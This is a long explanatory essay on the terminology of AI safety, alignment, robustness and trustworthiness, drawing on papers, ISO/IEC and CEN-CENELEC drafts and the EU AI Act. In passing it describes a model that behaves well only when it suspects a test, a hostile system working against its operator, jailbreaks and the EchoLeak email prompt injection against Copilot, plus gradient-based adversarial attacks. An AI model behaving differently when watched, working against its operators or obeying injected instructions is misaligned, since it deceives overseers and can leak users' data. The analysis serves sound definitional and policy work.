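| SN | Scope note | Research and practice that aim to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. Includes accidents, catastrophic and existential risks, discrimination, psychological harm, harmful output and the misuse of working systems. Excludes attacks on AI systems; for these use *AI security*. For the property of a system, use *safety of AI systems*. |
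| HN | History note | Until about 2015, writers used this term mainly for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. From 2016 they also used it for accidents in ordinary machine learning, and from about 2023 often for social harms and misuse. Many still use a narrower sense. For older material on discrimination, search *AI ethics* as well. |
| NT | Narrower terms | AI accident prevention; AI existential safety; prevention of harmful output |
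| RT | Related terms | AI alignment; AI ethics; AI security; safety engineering; safety of AI systems |
| SN, in the record for *AI security* | Reciprocal scope note | Protection of AI systems against theft, tampering and disruption. For harm that people do with a working system, use *AI safety*. |
| SN, in the record for *safety of AI systems* | Reciprocal scope note | Freedom of an AI system, in a given use, from unacceptable risk of harm. For the field of research, use *AI safety*. |

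In this thesaurus, the record determines which heading a topic goes under. A search for AI safety finds the paper on biased lending, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would want, and a reader interested only in extinction can use the narrower term, as Yudkowsky would. The subscriber's malicious code goes under AI safety. A paper on hacked brakes gets both headings because it concerns an attack and a crash. An editor who agreed with Lin and colleagues would move misuse to the other record, and the thesaurus would work just as well.

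Other disputes remain open. The history note follows Krueger and Albergotti on the early years, and Nelson could reasonably object to that. The note dates when the scope of safety widened but doesn't call the change progress or decline. "Unacceptable" is as vague in the last entry as it was in 1990, so two hospitals can apply the same wording to the same chatbot and disagree. Listing AI alignment as a related term shows a connection but leaves open whether alignment is a kind of safety.

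## Whether alignment is a kind of safety

Some researchers treat alignment and safety as almost the same thing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that alignment researchers must provide evidence that hazardous behaviours are absent, even when users attack the system or conditions change. A safety tester could describe the job the same way. By contrast, Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that alignment is not even a part of safety. Much of this disagreement arises because "alignment" has at least four meanings in current use.

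### Definitions of alignment

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really desire. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites this alongside two later formulations. The Asilomar AI Principles call for systems whose goals and behaviour match human values, while a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues addresses how to make agents follow the user's intentions. These formulations set different targets, because a person's desires, intentions and values can differ. For example, a smoker can desire a cigarette, intend to quit and value honesty more than either.

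In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with an operator if it is "trying to do" what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. If the assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned, because the mistake was about the facts. Learning more about the person would make the assistant better but no more aligned.

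Christiano admits that this definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear exactly how to apply the idea of a motive to an AI system. The training objective is a poor guide to a system's motives, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. He considers "what the operator wants" even harder to define than "trying". In a later interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment".

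Gabriel instead lists six things that a system could be aligned with, and finds a fault in each. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and could no longer eat. An agent that follows intentions avoids this, but people can intend something foolish or cruel. An agent could infer preferences from a person's behaviour, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people also act out of addiction or spite. It could follow the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, which would remove the mistakes but not the spite. An agent that served the person's objective interests would not help with self-harm, but it might steal, since stealing can be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore prefers moral values, which can include rights and fairness,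 although someone then has to decide whose values to use.

Other researchers have not settled on one of the six. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, found that the literature used the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that a system can satisfy its users while harming everyone else, for example by giving them misinformation they like to click on.

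The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the common definition of alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intended. But scientists do not know what coherent goals today's models have, if any, so most research deals only with behaviour. The paper therefore uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which the participants kept when they revised the document in 2026. They don't claim that their definitions are better than others, and they don't say what happens when creators and operators intend different things.

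The working definition is easier to test than Christiano's, but a system can meet it for the wrong reasons. A model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested would meet the definition during the test, even if it was never trying to do what its operator wanted.

In textbooks, alignment is also a stage of training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) places it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect people's judgements of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. A model is "aligned" in this sense once its developers have finished the procedure.

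| Meaning | What the system is aligned to | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: intent alignment | What its operator wants | Goals |
| Gabriel: instructions | The user's literal words | Behaviour |
| Intentions | What the user meant | Behaviour |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's past behaviour suggests | Behaviour |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Behaviour |
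| Interests | What is objectively good for the user | Behaviour |
| Values | What an individual or a society considers right | Behaviour |
| *Singapore Consensus*: common definition | What creators or operators intended | Goals, values and behaviour |
| Working definition | What somebody intended | Behaviour |
| Xiao and Zhu: stage of training | The examples and judgements in the training data | Whether developers carried out the procedure |

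*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who disagree about alignment often differ over what kind of thing they are aligning, as well as what they are aligning it to. If the system is a tool, it is aligned when it reliably does its tasks, so aligning it means making it better at them. On that view, one would expect alignment scores to rise with general capability. Christiano, by contrast, excludes ability from alignment.

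### Alignment as an empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, found an even longer list of targets in the literature, including standards, motives, expectations and norms of communication. They compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that refers to no fixed thing. People at a rally can all cheer for "change" while some want lower taxes and others higher pensions. *User-Centered-Design as an Empty Signifier in the Context of Developing Digital Applications* (2025) explains that such a term gains power by absorbing contradictory demands, and that it sets the contradictions aside without resolving them.

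Laclau also wrote of floating signifiers, whose meaning shifts with the context. Empty signifiers have more to do with power, because a group that gives such a word its own meaning can present its aims as everyone's. Kirk and colleagues fear that this will happen with alignment if the preferences of a few American companies and their annotators pass for "human values".

A speaker at a conference can call for AI aligned with human values without saying what those values are. But a developer who wants to train a model on them needs data, so someone has to write a question for the annotators, decide how much guidance to give them and choose whom to hire. If one annotator prefers frank answers and another prefers tactful ones, choosing one over the other affects what the model learns.

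Kirk and colleagues propose that dataset developers state two of these decisions. They should say whether they asked about quality in general or about a named trait, such as honesty, and whether they gave annotators a detailed definition or let them use their own. The two decisions give four types of dataset:

| | Annotators follow a given definition | Annotators use their own |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | Researchers ask which summary is best and describe in detail what makes a summary good | Internet users vote for the better of two chatbot answers |
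| Named trait | Google researchers ask about safety and base its definition on the company's AI principles | Anthropic researchers ask about helpfulness and harmlessness and mostly let annotators interpret both |

The developer treats disagreement among annotators as noise when they were given a definition to follow, but when they use their own definitions, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to study. Kirk and colleagues recommend neither approach, but they quote a team that called the judging of summaries "subjective" and, on the same page, discussed averaging away the differences as noise. They also warn that letting annotators decide is less democratic than it looks if the only annotators are a few crowdworkers in the United States.

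"Alignment" is ambiguous rather than meaningless, because Christiano's definition and Gabriel's six differ but all have some content. "Empty" is therefore too strong a word for what Kirk and colleagues found. The quotations show that many meanings coexist, but not that any group benefits from the confusion. The framework is still useful for training data, because developers must choose a meaning to use it. However, it cannot express Christiano's definition, because all four types of dataset record what people think of a model's outputs, not what the model is trying to do.

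### Khlaaf's case for separating alignment from safety

System requirements state what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent or needs. Khlaaf argues that value alignment, as the Asilomar principles define it, is one type of system requirement, because intent and needs are subjective human values. Safety is a separate matter, because safety engineers consider the harm a system could do both when it meets its requirements perfectly and when it fails to meet them.

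In her example, a driverless car has a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could meet this requirement every time by swerving in front of other traffic. Under the corresponding safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if another road user, travelling at a legal speed, would then have to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate reduces a vehicle's speed by about 7 km/h every second.

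Khlaaf also separates both ideas from risk. One hazard in her paper is a language model that writes biased text, harming some groups more than others. She rates the harm's severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An assessor can make both ratings without knowing whether the model is doing what its developer intended.

She objects to merging alignment with safety because it lets developers call a system safe when it merely does what they intended. Developers with good intentions still need a risk assessment. They can specify values that forbid harm and still miss hazards, because AI systems are complex, run at a large scale and fail in new ways.

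Her distinction depends on who counts as a stakeholder. If the other drivers count, not having to brake hard is a stakeholder need, and the rule about lane boundaries is a system requirement too. Her definition of safety also covers "undesirable" effects, and what is undesirable depends on someone's values. But the two kinds of work still differ in practice. An assessor checks alignment by comparing the system with what people asked for, and assesses risk by looking for harms that nobody thought to rule out.

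### Applying the all-and-some test

If alignment is a kind of safety, every aligned system must be safe. Suppose a stalker asks an AI assistant to work out from some holiday photographs where his former partner now lives. The assistant understands what he wants, tries to help and finds the address. It is aligned with him by Christiano's definition and by the first four of Gabriel's, but the woman is now in danger. Even when the operator means well, an assistant that meets Christiano's definition can try its best and still overlook a harmful side effect.

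The reverse claim, that every safe system is aligned, also fails. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by maximising its score. It collected points by going round in circles and never finished the race. The agent did not behave as its developers intended, but it was too limited to hurt anyone. This example is less clear under Christiano's definition, because he doubts whether the question of alignment makes sense for a system that cannot recognise its operator. A better example under his definition would be a capable system that works against its operator but cannot escape a secure computer.

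Aligned systems and safe systems therefore overlap in the same way as parrots and pets, and a thesaurus should link them as related terms. This result holds for most of the definitions but not all of them:

| Meaning of alignment | Is every aligned system safe? | Is every safe system aligned? | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to do what the operator wants | No; the operator may want harm, or the system may make a mistake | No; a secure computer may contain a hostile system | Associative |
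| Following instructions, intentions, preferences or interests | No; all of these can conflict with other people's safety | No; the boat is a counterexample for intentions | Associative |
| Following moral values | Only if the values rule out intolerable risks and the system always succeeds | No; a harmless system may still be unfair | Hierarchical under those conditions, otherwise associative |
| Following some plausible human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes | Yes, by definition | No | Hierarchical |
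| Behaving as intended | No, if intended harm counts | No; the boat is a counterexample | Associative |
| Having no hazardous behaviours | Nearly | Nearly | Almost the same concept |
| Having gone through a stage of training | No; the training may not work | No; a simple system may not need it | Associative |

The fourth meaning is what Gabriel calls the minimalist conception of alignment. Alignment in this sense is a kind of safety only because the definition includes safety, so nobody can use it to find out whether a system is safe. Gabriel contrasts the minimalist conception with a maximalist one, in which AI follows the correct or best values for a whole society, and notes that a safe and reliable system could fall far short of the maximalist standard.

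If alignment means "behaving as intended", whether it is a kind of safety also depends on the definition of safety. Lin and colleagues count only unintended harm as a safety failure, and write that safety aims to make systems operate in accordance with human intent and values. By their definition, the stalker's assistant has a security problem, because the stalker intended the harm. If the operator's intentions also cover side effects, a system that always behaves as intended causes no unintended harm. Every aligned system is then safe, and the link is hierarchical. This does not follow under the engineering definition of safety, because the former partner is in the same danger whatever the stalker intended.

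### Alignment research as a part of safety research

People who treat alignment as part of safety can reasonably reply that the test compares the wrong things. They can say that alignment research is part of safety research. An engineer who designs better brakes works on road safety, even though bank robbers' cars have brakes too. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It doesn't have to prevent every harm, so the stalker and the boat don't count against this view.

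The history of the term supports this reply. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger writes that people invented "alignment" as a name for the hard technical problem within existential safety of making an AI that people can safely trust to act for them. Christiano originally described his work as part of the "control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the danger that an AI might have different preferences from its operator's. One approach is to lock the AI in a secure box, and another is alignment, which tries to prevent the difference in preferences from arising. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* similarly lists alignment, control and interpretability as methods that grew out of the safety agenda of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

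Supporters can also argue that misalignment becomes a hazard in its own right as systems become more capable. The boat was harmless because it could only steer around a game. A system with the same fault that controlled a power grid could cause blackouts while its score went up. Gabriel argues more generally that an almost correct objective can still lead to disaster when a powerful system optimises it.

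This is convincing for the research that Christiano and Krueger have in mind, but much of what people now call alignment research has a different aim. Krueger traces the change to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French, but it did not follow instructions, so a user had to write a list of other fruits with their translations for the model to continue. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting models to do what people want, when it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do it. A team that trains a model to translate the names of fruits on request is doing alignment work in the newer sense, and may not be trying to prevent any harm.

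Krueger also warns safety researchers against assuming that solving alignment would be enough. Developers would still need to show that they had succeeded, which he thinks may be harder than alignment itself, because training does not reveal a model's goals. No model is perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. An AI could also be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that successful alignment would not ensure the safety of society, which also depends on how AI systems, people and institutions interact. If these objections hold, alignment research can still be part of safety research, but a developer's statement that a model is aligned is not enough to infer that it is safe.

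### Draft entries for "alignment"

The draft record for "AI safety" listed "AI alignment" as a single related term. Because "alignment" is ambiguous, a thesaurus would do better to split the term into at least three entries. The entries below, like the draft record, are only illustrations.

| Preferred term | Scope note | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment research | Research that aims to prevent harm by making AI systems pursue the goals or values that people want them to. For techniques that make models more useful, use *alignment training*. | BT AI safety |
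| intent alignment | Property of an AI system that is trying to do what its operator wants. Includes systems that make mistakes and systems whose operators want harm. | RT safety of AI systems |
| alignment training | Fine-tuning of a pre-trained model on example responses or human feedback. For research that aims to prevent harm, use *AI alignment research*. | BT model training; RT AI alignment research |

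Only the first entry goes under AI safety. "Alignment training" could not go under "safety of AI systems" even if the training always worked, because training is an activity and safety is a property. Some work needs both headings, such as a paper on using human feedback to stop models from deceiving people. Khlaaf could accept the second entry, since listing a term as related does not make it a subset. She might still object to the first, because readers who see alignment research listed under AI safety may conclude that an aligned system is safe.

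## What a claim of robustness has to specify

Robustness looks easier to define than safety or alignment because it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's values. ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines an AI system as robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances". In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues trace this wording to the first part of the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). ISO/IEC had closed the vote on the draft by April 28, 2026, but the draft can still change before publication.

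No system meets the definition if "under any circumstances" is taken literally. A speech recogniser, for example, cannot transcribe a recording in which static has drowned out every word, and one such failure is enough to disprove the claim. The definition also covers far more cases than anyone can test, so no number of passed tests can prove that a system meets it. There are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and a billion test images would cover almost none of them. Passing those tests would support a claim about the remaining images only if they were similar to the tested ones, and BSI, the British standards body, warns that performance on some inputs need not represent performance on others.

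A mathematical proof can cover more cases than a test can. For example, it might show that a classifier gives the same answer for every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the series, explains how to select and apply methods for such proofs. But someone must first specify the range of changes and the expected response, and the result holds only within that range.

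### How the ISO/IEC draft narrows the definition

The ISO/IEC draft defines robustness broadly, but then describes it as consisting of "multiple related properties". It separates these properties using the concept of a domain, the subset of possible inputs that developers design a system to handle. Its main example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany.

In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that region, such as background voices, a cheap microphone or a corrupted file. It also concerns rare but legitimate inputs, such as English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside the region, such as Austrian German, which has some words and pronunciations of its own. Users can learn what to expect in Austria from tests on Austrian speakers, but those tests do not make the system a product for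 Austria.

Familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions also count as out-of-distribution. In the draft's example, the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. If the system transcribes 96% of women's words correctly and 88% of men's, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89.6%. No individual recording is harder to understand, so a test that adds noise to recordings would not reveal this drop.

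The draft requires organisations to specify the perturbations, meaning the changes the system should withstand, and to set a threshold before the assessment. The threshold is the largest drop in performance, or the highest failure rate, that still counts as robust. It should reflect the task, the use and existing good practice, but the draft gives no number. Two companies could therefore measure the same drop, justify different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts.

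How an assessor measures the drop in performance depends on the change. For noise, the assessor can play the same sentence with and without it and count how often the system fails. The assessor can't do this for a dialect, because the German and Austrian recordings come from different people, so the assessor measures performance on each set and subtracts one result from the other.

Stability, which the draft defines separately, is the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations. A stable system can still be wrong. If a speech recogniser outputs "Donnerstag" (Thursday) whenever somebody says "Dienstag" (Tuesday), with or without noise, it is stable but useless for booking appointments. In other cases the output should change. In one test the draft describes, the assessor adds a positive phrase to the end of a text, and a program judges whether the text is positive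 or negative. The program's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

The draft's classification places distribution-shift robustness under its in-domain heading, although the draft elsewhere treats differently distributed data as out-of-distribution. The draft also allows organisations to achieve robustness by having the system detect unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a human operator. A telephone service that passed every Austrian caller to a human operator could be robust in this sense even if its speech model understood no Austrian German.

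### The facets of a robustness claim

Tamponi and colleagues ask of any claim of robustness what has to remain stable and against which changes. They build on the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what changes, and the domain is the range of changes to consider. The ISO/IEC draft uses "domain" to mean a region of inputs, so readers of both works can easily confuse the two meanings.

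Facet analysis, the librarians' method of splitting a subject into independent aspects, gives a slightly longer list:

| Facet | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What has to hold up? | Accuracy; share of urgent cases found; unchanged output |
| Reference inputs | What is the starting point for the comparison? | Clear recordings of German speakers; photographs taken in daylight |
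| Change | How do the new inputs differ? | Noise; dialect; typing errors; different wording |
| Choice of change | Does an adversary choose it? | No; yes, seeing only outputs; yes, with full access to the model |
| Tolerance | How much loss is acceptable? | None; 2 percentage points; 5 percentage points |
| Case that counts | Is the result an average or the worst case? | Average over all changes; worst change for each input |

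The choice of property depends on which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects harmless videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter may reject some acceptable videos as long as nearly everything it lets through is harmless. A shop may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves. Overall accuracy would not reflect either preference. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more broadly that judging robustness by accuracy and similar scores has no theoretical justification, and proposes a different measure based on a theory of how to validate models.

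Not every system has an adversary. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against deliberate manipulation is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus. The acceptable loss is also smaller where errors do more damage, as in clinical decisions.

A general formula connects the facets:

P(perturbed inputs) ≥ P(reference inputs) − t

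P is the chosen performance measure, where higher is better, and t is the tolerance. The perturbed inputs are the reference inputs after the change, or comparable inputs from the new conditions. A system is robust in the sense the speaker specified if the inequality holds.

An average-case claim takes the mean of P over all the changes in the test. A worst-case claim counts an input as correct only if the system gets it right under every allowed change. The difference can be very large. For example, a classifier might get every clear recording right but fail on a different 5% of the recordings under each of ten background noises. Its average accuracy in noise is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is 50%, because it fails on half of the recordings under at least one noise.

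The formula compares a system only with itself, so it can favour bad systems. A speech recogniser that gets 50% of words right in silence and 49% in noise meets a tolerance of 2 percentage points. One that falls from 98% to 90% does not, although it is far better in both conditions. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the system performs under the reference conditions.

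Most of the definitions that Tamponi and colleagues collected fit the formula and differ only in the values of the facets. One concerns shifts in real-world data, another the replacement of words in a text, and a third errors in the model's own parameters. For these definitions, "robust" on its own is too general rather than ambiguous, and a speaker can fix that by specifying the facets. But some computer vision researchers have also used "robustness" to mean performance on test images that the model has not seen. This meaning involves no comparison between two conditions, so it is a separate concept that no choice of facet values can produce, and it needs a different label.

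### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinic in Germany uses a classifier to sort telephone messages into urgent and routine. The clinic tests it on 1,000 messages from callers in Germany, 100 of them urgent, and on another 1,000 from callers who speak Austrian German.

| Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean recordings, callers from Germany | 95% |
| The same recordings with background noise, average of ten noises | 92% |
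| Clean recordings, Austrian German | 84% |
| Clean recordings from Germany, each with a faint sound that an attacker has designed to cause an error | 11% |

Whether the classifier is robust depends on the claim:

| Property | Reference inputs | Change | Case that counts | Tolerance | Check | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Noise | Average | 5 points | 92 ≥ 90 | Yes |
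| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Noise | Average | 2 points | 92 ≥ 93 | No |
| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Noise | Worst of the ten noises for each message | 5 points | 78 ≥ 90 | No |
| Urgent messages found | Germany, clean | Noise | Average | 5 points | 70 ≥ 91 | No |
| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Austrian German | Average | 5 points | 84 ≥ 90 | No |
| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Austrian German | Average | 12 points | 84 ≥ 83 | Yes |
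| Accuracy | Austria, clean | Noise | Average | 5 points | 80 ≥ 79 | Yes |
| Accuracy | Germany, clean | Attacker's sound | Worst the attacker finds | 5 points | 11 ≥ 90 | No |

The row on urgent messages would probably worry the clinic most. On clean recordings, the classifier makes 50 mistakes, including 4 urgent messages that it marks as routine. In noise, it makes 80 mistakes on average, including 30 missed urgent messages. Because accuracy falls by only 3 points, a salesperson could still truthfully call the classifier robust to noise, even though the share of urgent messages it finds falls from 96% to 70%.

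The 11% depends on the method of attack as well as on the classifier. The ISO/IEC draft measures adversarial robustness as the error rate when an attacker can change each input by no more than a fixed amount, and it lists several ways to search for changes that cause errors. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each value in the input would increase the model's error, then moves every value one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates after each one, while staying within the limit. A better search usually finds more failures, so a good score may only mean that the attack was weak. Accuracy under the worst allowed changes can be lower than the measured accuracy but never higher.

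The clinic could also choose its reference inputs badly. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) mentions an image model that has learned to take grass as a sign of a cow. If nearly all the test photographs show cows in meadows, such a model can do well on them, even with added noise, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Hornischer looks for limits that would apply to any reasonable way of making robustness precise, so specifying every facet may not remove all the difficulties.

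### Jailbreaks and rewording

People who call a language model robust often mean either that its answers stay the same when somebody rewords a question, or that it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. For agents, such as assistants that can read email, robustness can also mean resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that meant a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

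| Facet | Stability under rewording | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Same answer | Refusal | Completion of the user's task without leaks |
| Reference inputs | Ordinary questions | Harmful requests in plain words | Ordinary documents and emails |
| Change | Typing errors, synonyms | Any wording that might work | Added instructions |
| Choice of change | Chance, or a neutral tester | The user | An outsider |
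| Case that counts | Usually the average | Usually the worst | Usually the worst |

Stability under rewording does not imply resistance to jailbreaks. A model that explained how to make nerve gas however anyone phrased the question would be perfectly stable under rewording but have no resistance to jailbreaks. A model that refused every request would do perfectly on both and be useless.

Whether a robustness claim describes the average or the worst case matters more for jailbreaks than for background noise. If one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model refuses 99.9% of the time. But a user may need only one success, and someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

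To test robustness to rewording, the tester has to know which changes preserve the meaning. According to Tamponi and colleagues, La Malfa and colleagues measure the robustness of text classifiers by a safe radius, roughly how far word substitutions can move a text without changing its classification. But replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a film review is a single substitution that should change the classification. A larger radius is therefore better only if the permitted substitutions leave the correct classification the same.

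### Robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in hiring or healthcare. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the article for giving no parameters, metrics or thresholds.

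*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates the two requirements by cause. Paragraph 4 of the article, on robustness, covers unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both, calling the first non-adversarial and the second adversarial. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, non-adversarial robustness falls under the Act's robustness requirement and adversarial robustness under its cybersecurity requirement. Evidence of adversarial robustness therefore supports compliance with paragraph 5, not paragraph 4.

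The Act divides the subject by whether an adversary chooses the change. This division is reasonable because accidents happen at some rate that a company can estimate, while attackers look for the weakest point and come back to it. A checksum, to use Lin and colleagues' example, catches noise on a line but not forgery. But the input often doesn't show the cause. A camera may see the same pattern on a road sign whether it was made by splashed mud or by somebody with paint, and the same training could correct both errors. After a crash, the company may be unable to find out which paragraph of the Act covers the failure.

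The law's wording is also inconsistent. Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, includes resilience against attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness and safety". Nolte and colleagues regard this as a remnant. They also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage a system, whether or not anyone intends it. Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds much stricter.

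Other writers on the Act divide the subject differently. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which matches the Act's requirements to benchmarks for language models, separates the two under the headings "Robustness and Predictability" and "Cyberattack Resilience". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups shifting data, adversarial attacks and broken components under "technical robustness and safety", the phrase from Recital 27. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for both kinds, and describes the adversarial kind as continuing to work as intended when users or third parties try to get around the safeguards.

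The word "users" matters for jailbreaks. A paying subscriber who talks a chatbot into writing malicious code does so deliberately, so the result does not look like an error or fault under paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 may not apply either, because it concerns unauthorised third parties and the subscriber has permission to use the chatbot. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites a recital that similarly connects cybersecurity with "malicious third parties". A lawyer could reply that permission to use a chatbot does not include permission to defeat its safeguards, which would bring the subscriber under paragraph 5. *Regulating AI Agents* avoids the difficulty by including users, but the article's wording does not clearly support that reading.

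### Adversarial examples in the draft European standard

The Act is clearer about adversarial examples. Paragraph 5 lists "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, and describes them as inputs designed to make the model err. EU law therefore treats them as a cybersecurity matter, whereas the ISO/IEC draft treats resistance to them as a kind of in-domain robustness. The same test result can appear under "robustness" in a report that follows ISO/IEC and under "cybersecurity" in the file for a European regulator.

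The European standards bodies follow the Act in their draft prEN 18282 of May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*), which supports paragraph 5 and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial attacks. The draft also has requirements for adversarial testing, in which the company identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and considers what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can decide the result, since an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate damaging changes directly, while one who sees only its answers has to work by trial and error. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A company that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

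Even so, "robustness" reappears in the cybersecurity draft, whose introduction warns that attacks can compromise a system's accuracy, robustness, security and trustworthiness. This warning makes sense only if robustness includes some ability to withstand attacks, or if an attack can leave the system less able to cope with accidents.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example is also wider than the draft's stated scope. CEN-CENELEC defines one as an input with a small perturbation, compared with a typical or expected input, that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". This definition does not mention an attacker, although the scope, like the Act, refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake. "Small" and "significantly" are vague, so testers will have to choose their own cutoffs. The draft has separate entries for prompt injection, where an attacker gives a system instructions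 that conflict with its intended use. Prompt injection need not involve a small change.

If a caller's cough leads the invented clinic's classifier to mark an urgent message as routine, the recording meets the draft's definition of an adversarial example. It still falls outside the draft's scope, because nobody designed the cough to cause a mistake. Such errors would presumably come under a different European draft, prEN 18229-2, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as "Accuracy and robustness".

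## What trustworthiness is made of

The European draft on accuracy and robustness is the second part of a series titled "AI trustworthiness framework", which implies that robustness is one component of trustworthiness. Official accounts of trustworthiness usually give a short definition, or none, and then list its components. The lists differ, even when they come from the same committee.

### The main lists

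The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 people appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, quotes the group's starting point that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group developed this into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

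In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework also lists seven items, but they are characteristics of the system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; how well people can explain and interpret what it does; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

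Under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), which covers information technology in general, something is trustworthy if it can meet its stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". The vocabulary lists 15 characteristics as examples. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, an advisory group proposed the definition after collecting contributions and distilling their common elements.

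ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terminology, has almost the same definition but only 12 examples, which Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), shows that the standard also has a separate clause on trustworthiness with eight topics: robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. Only reliability, resilience and transparency are also among the 12 examples. The standard's introduction has another list, which puts trustworthiness beside robustness, reliability and safety as if it were a property of the same rank.

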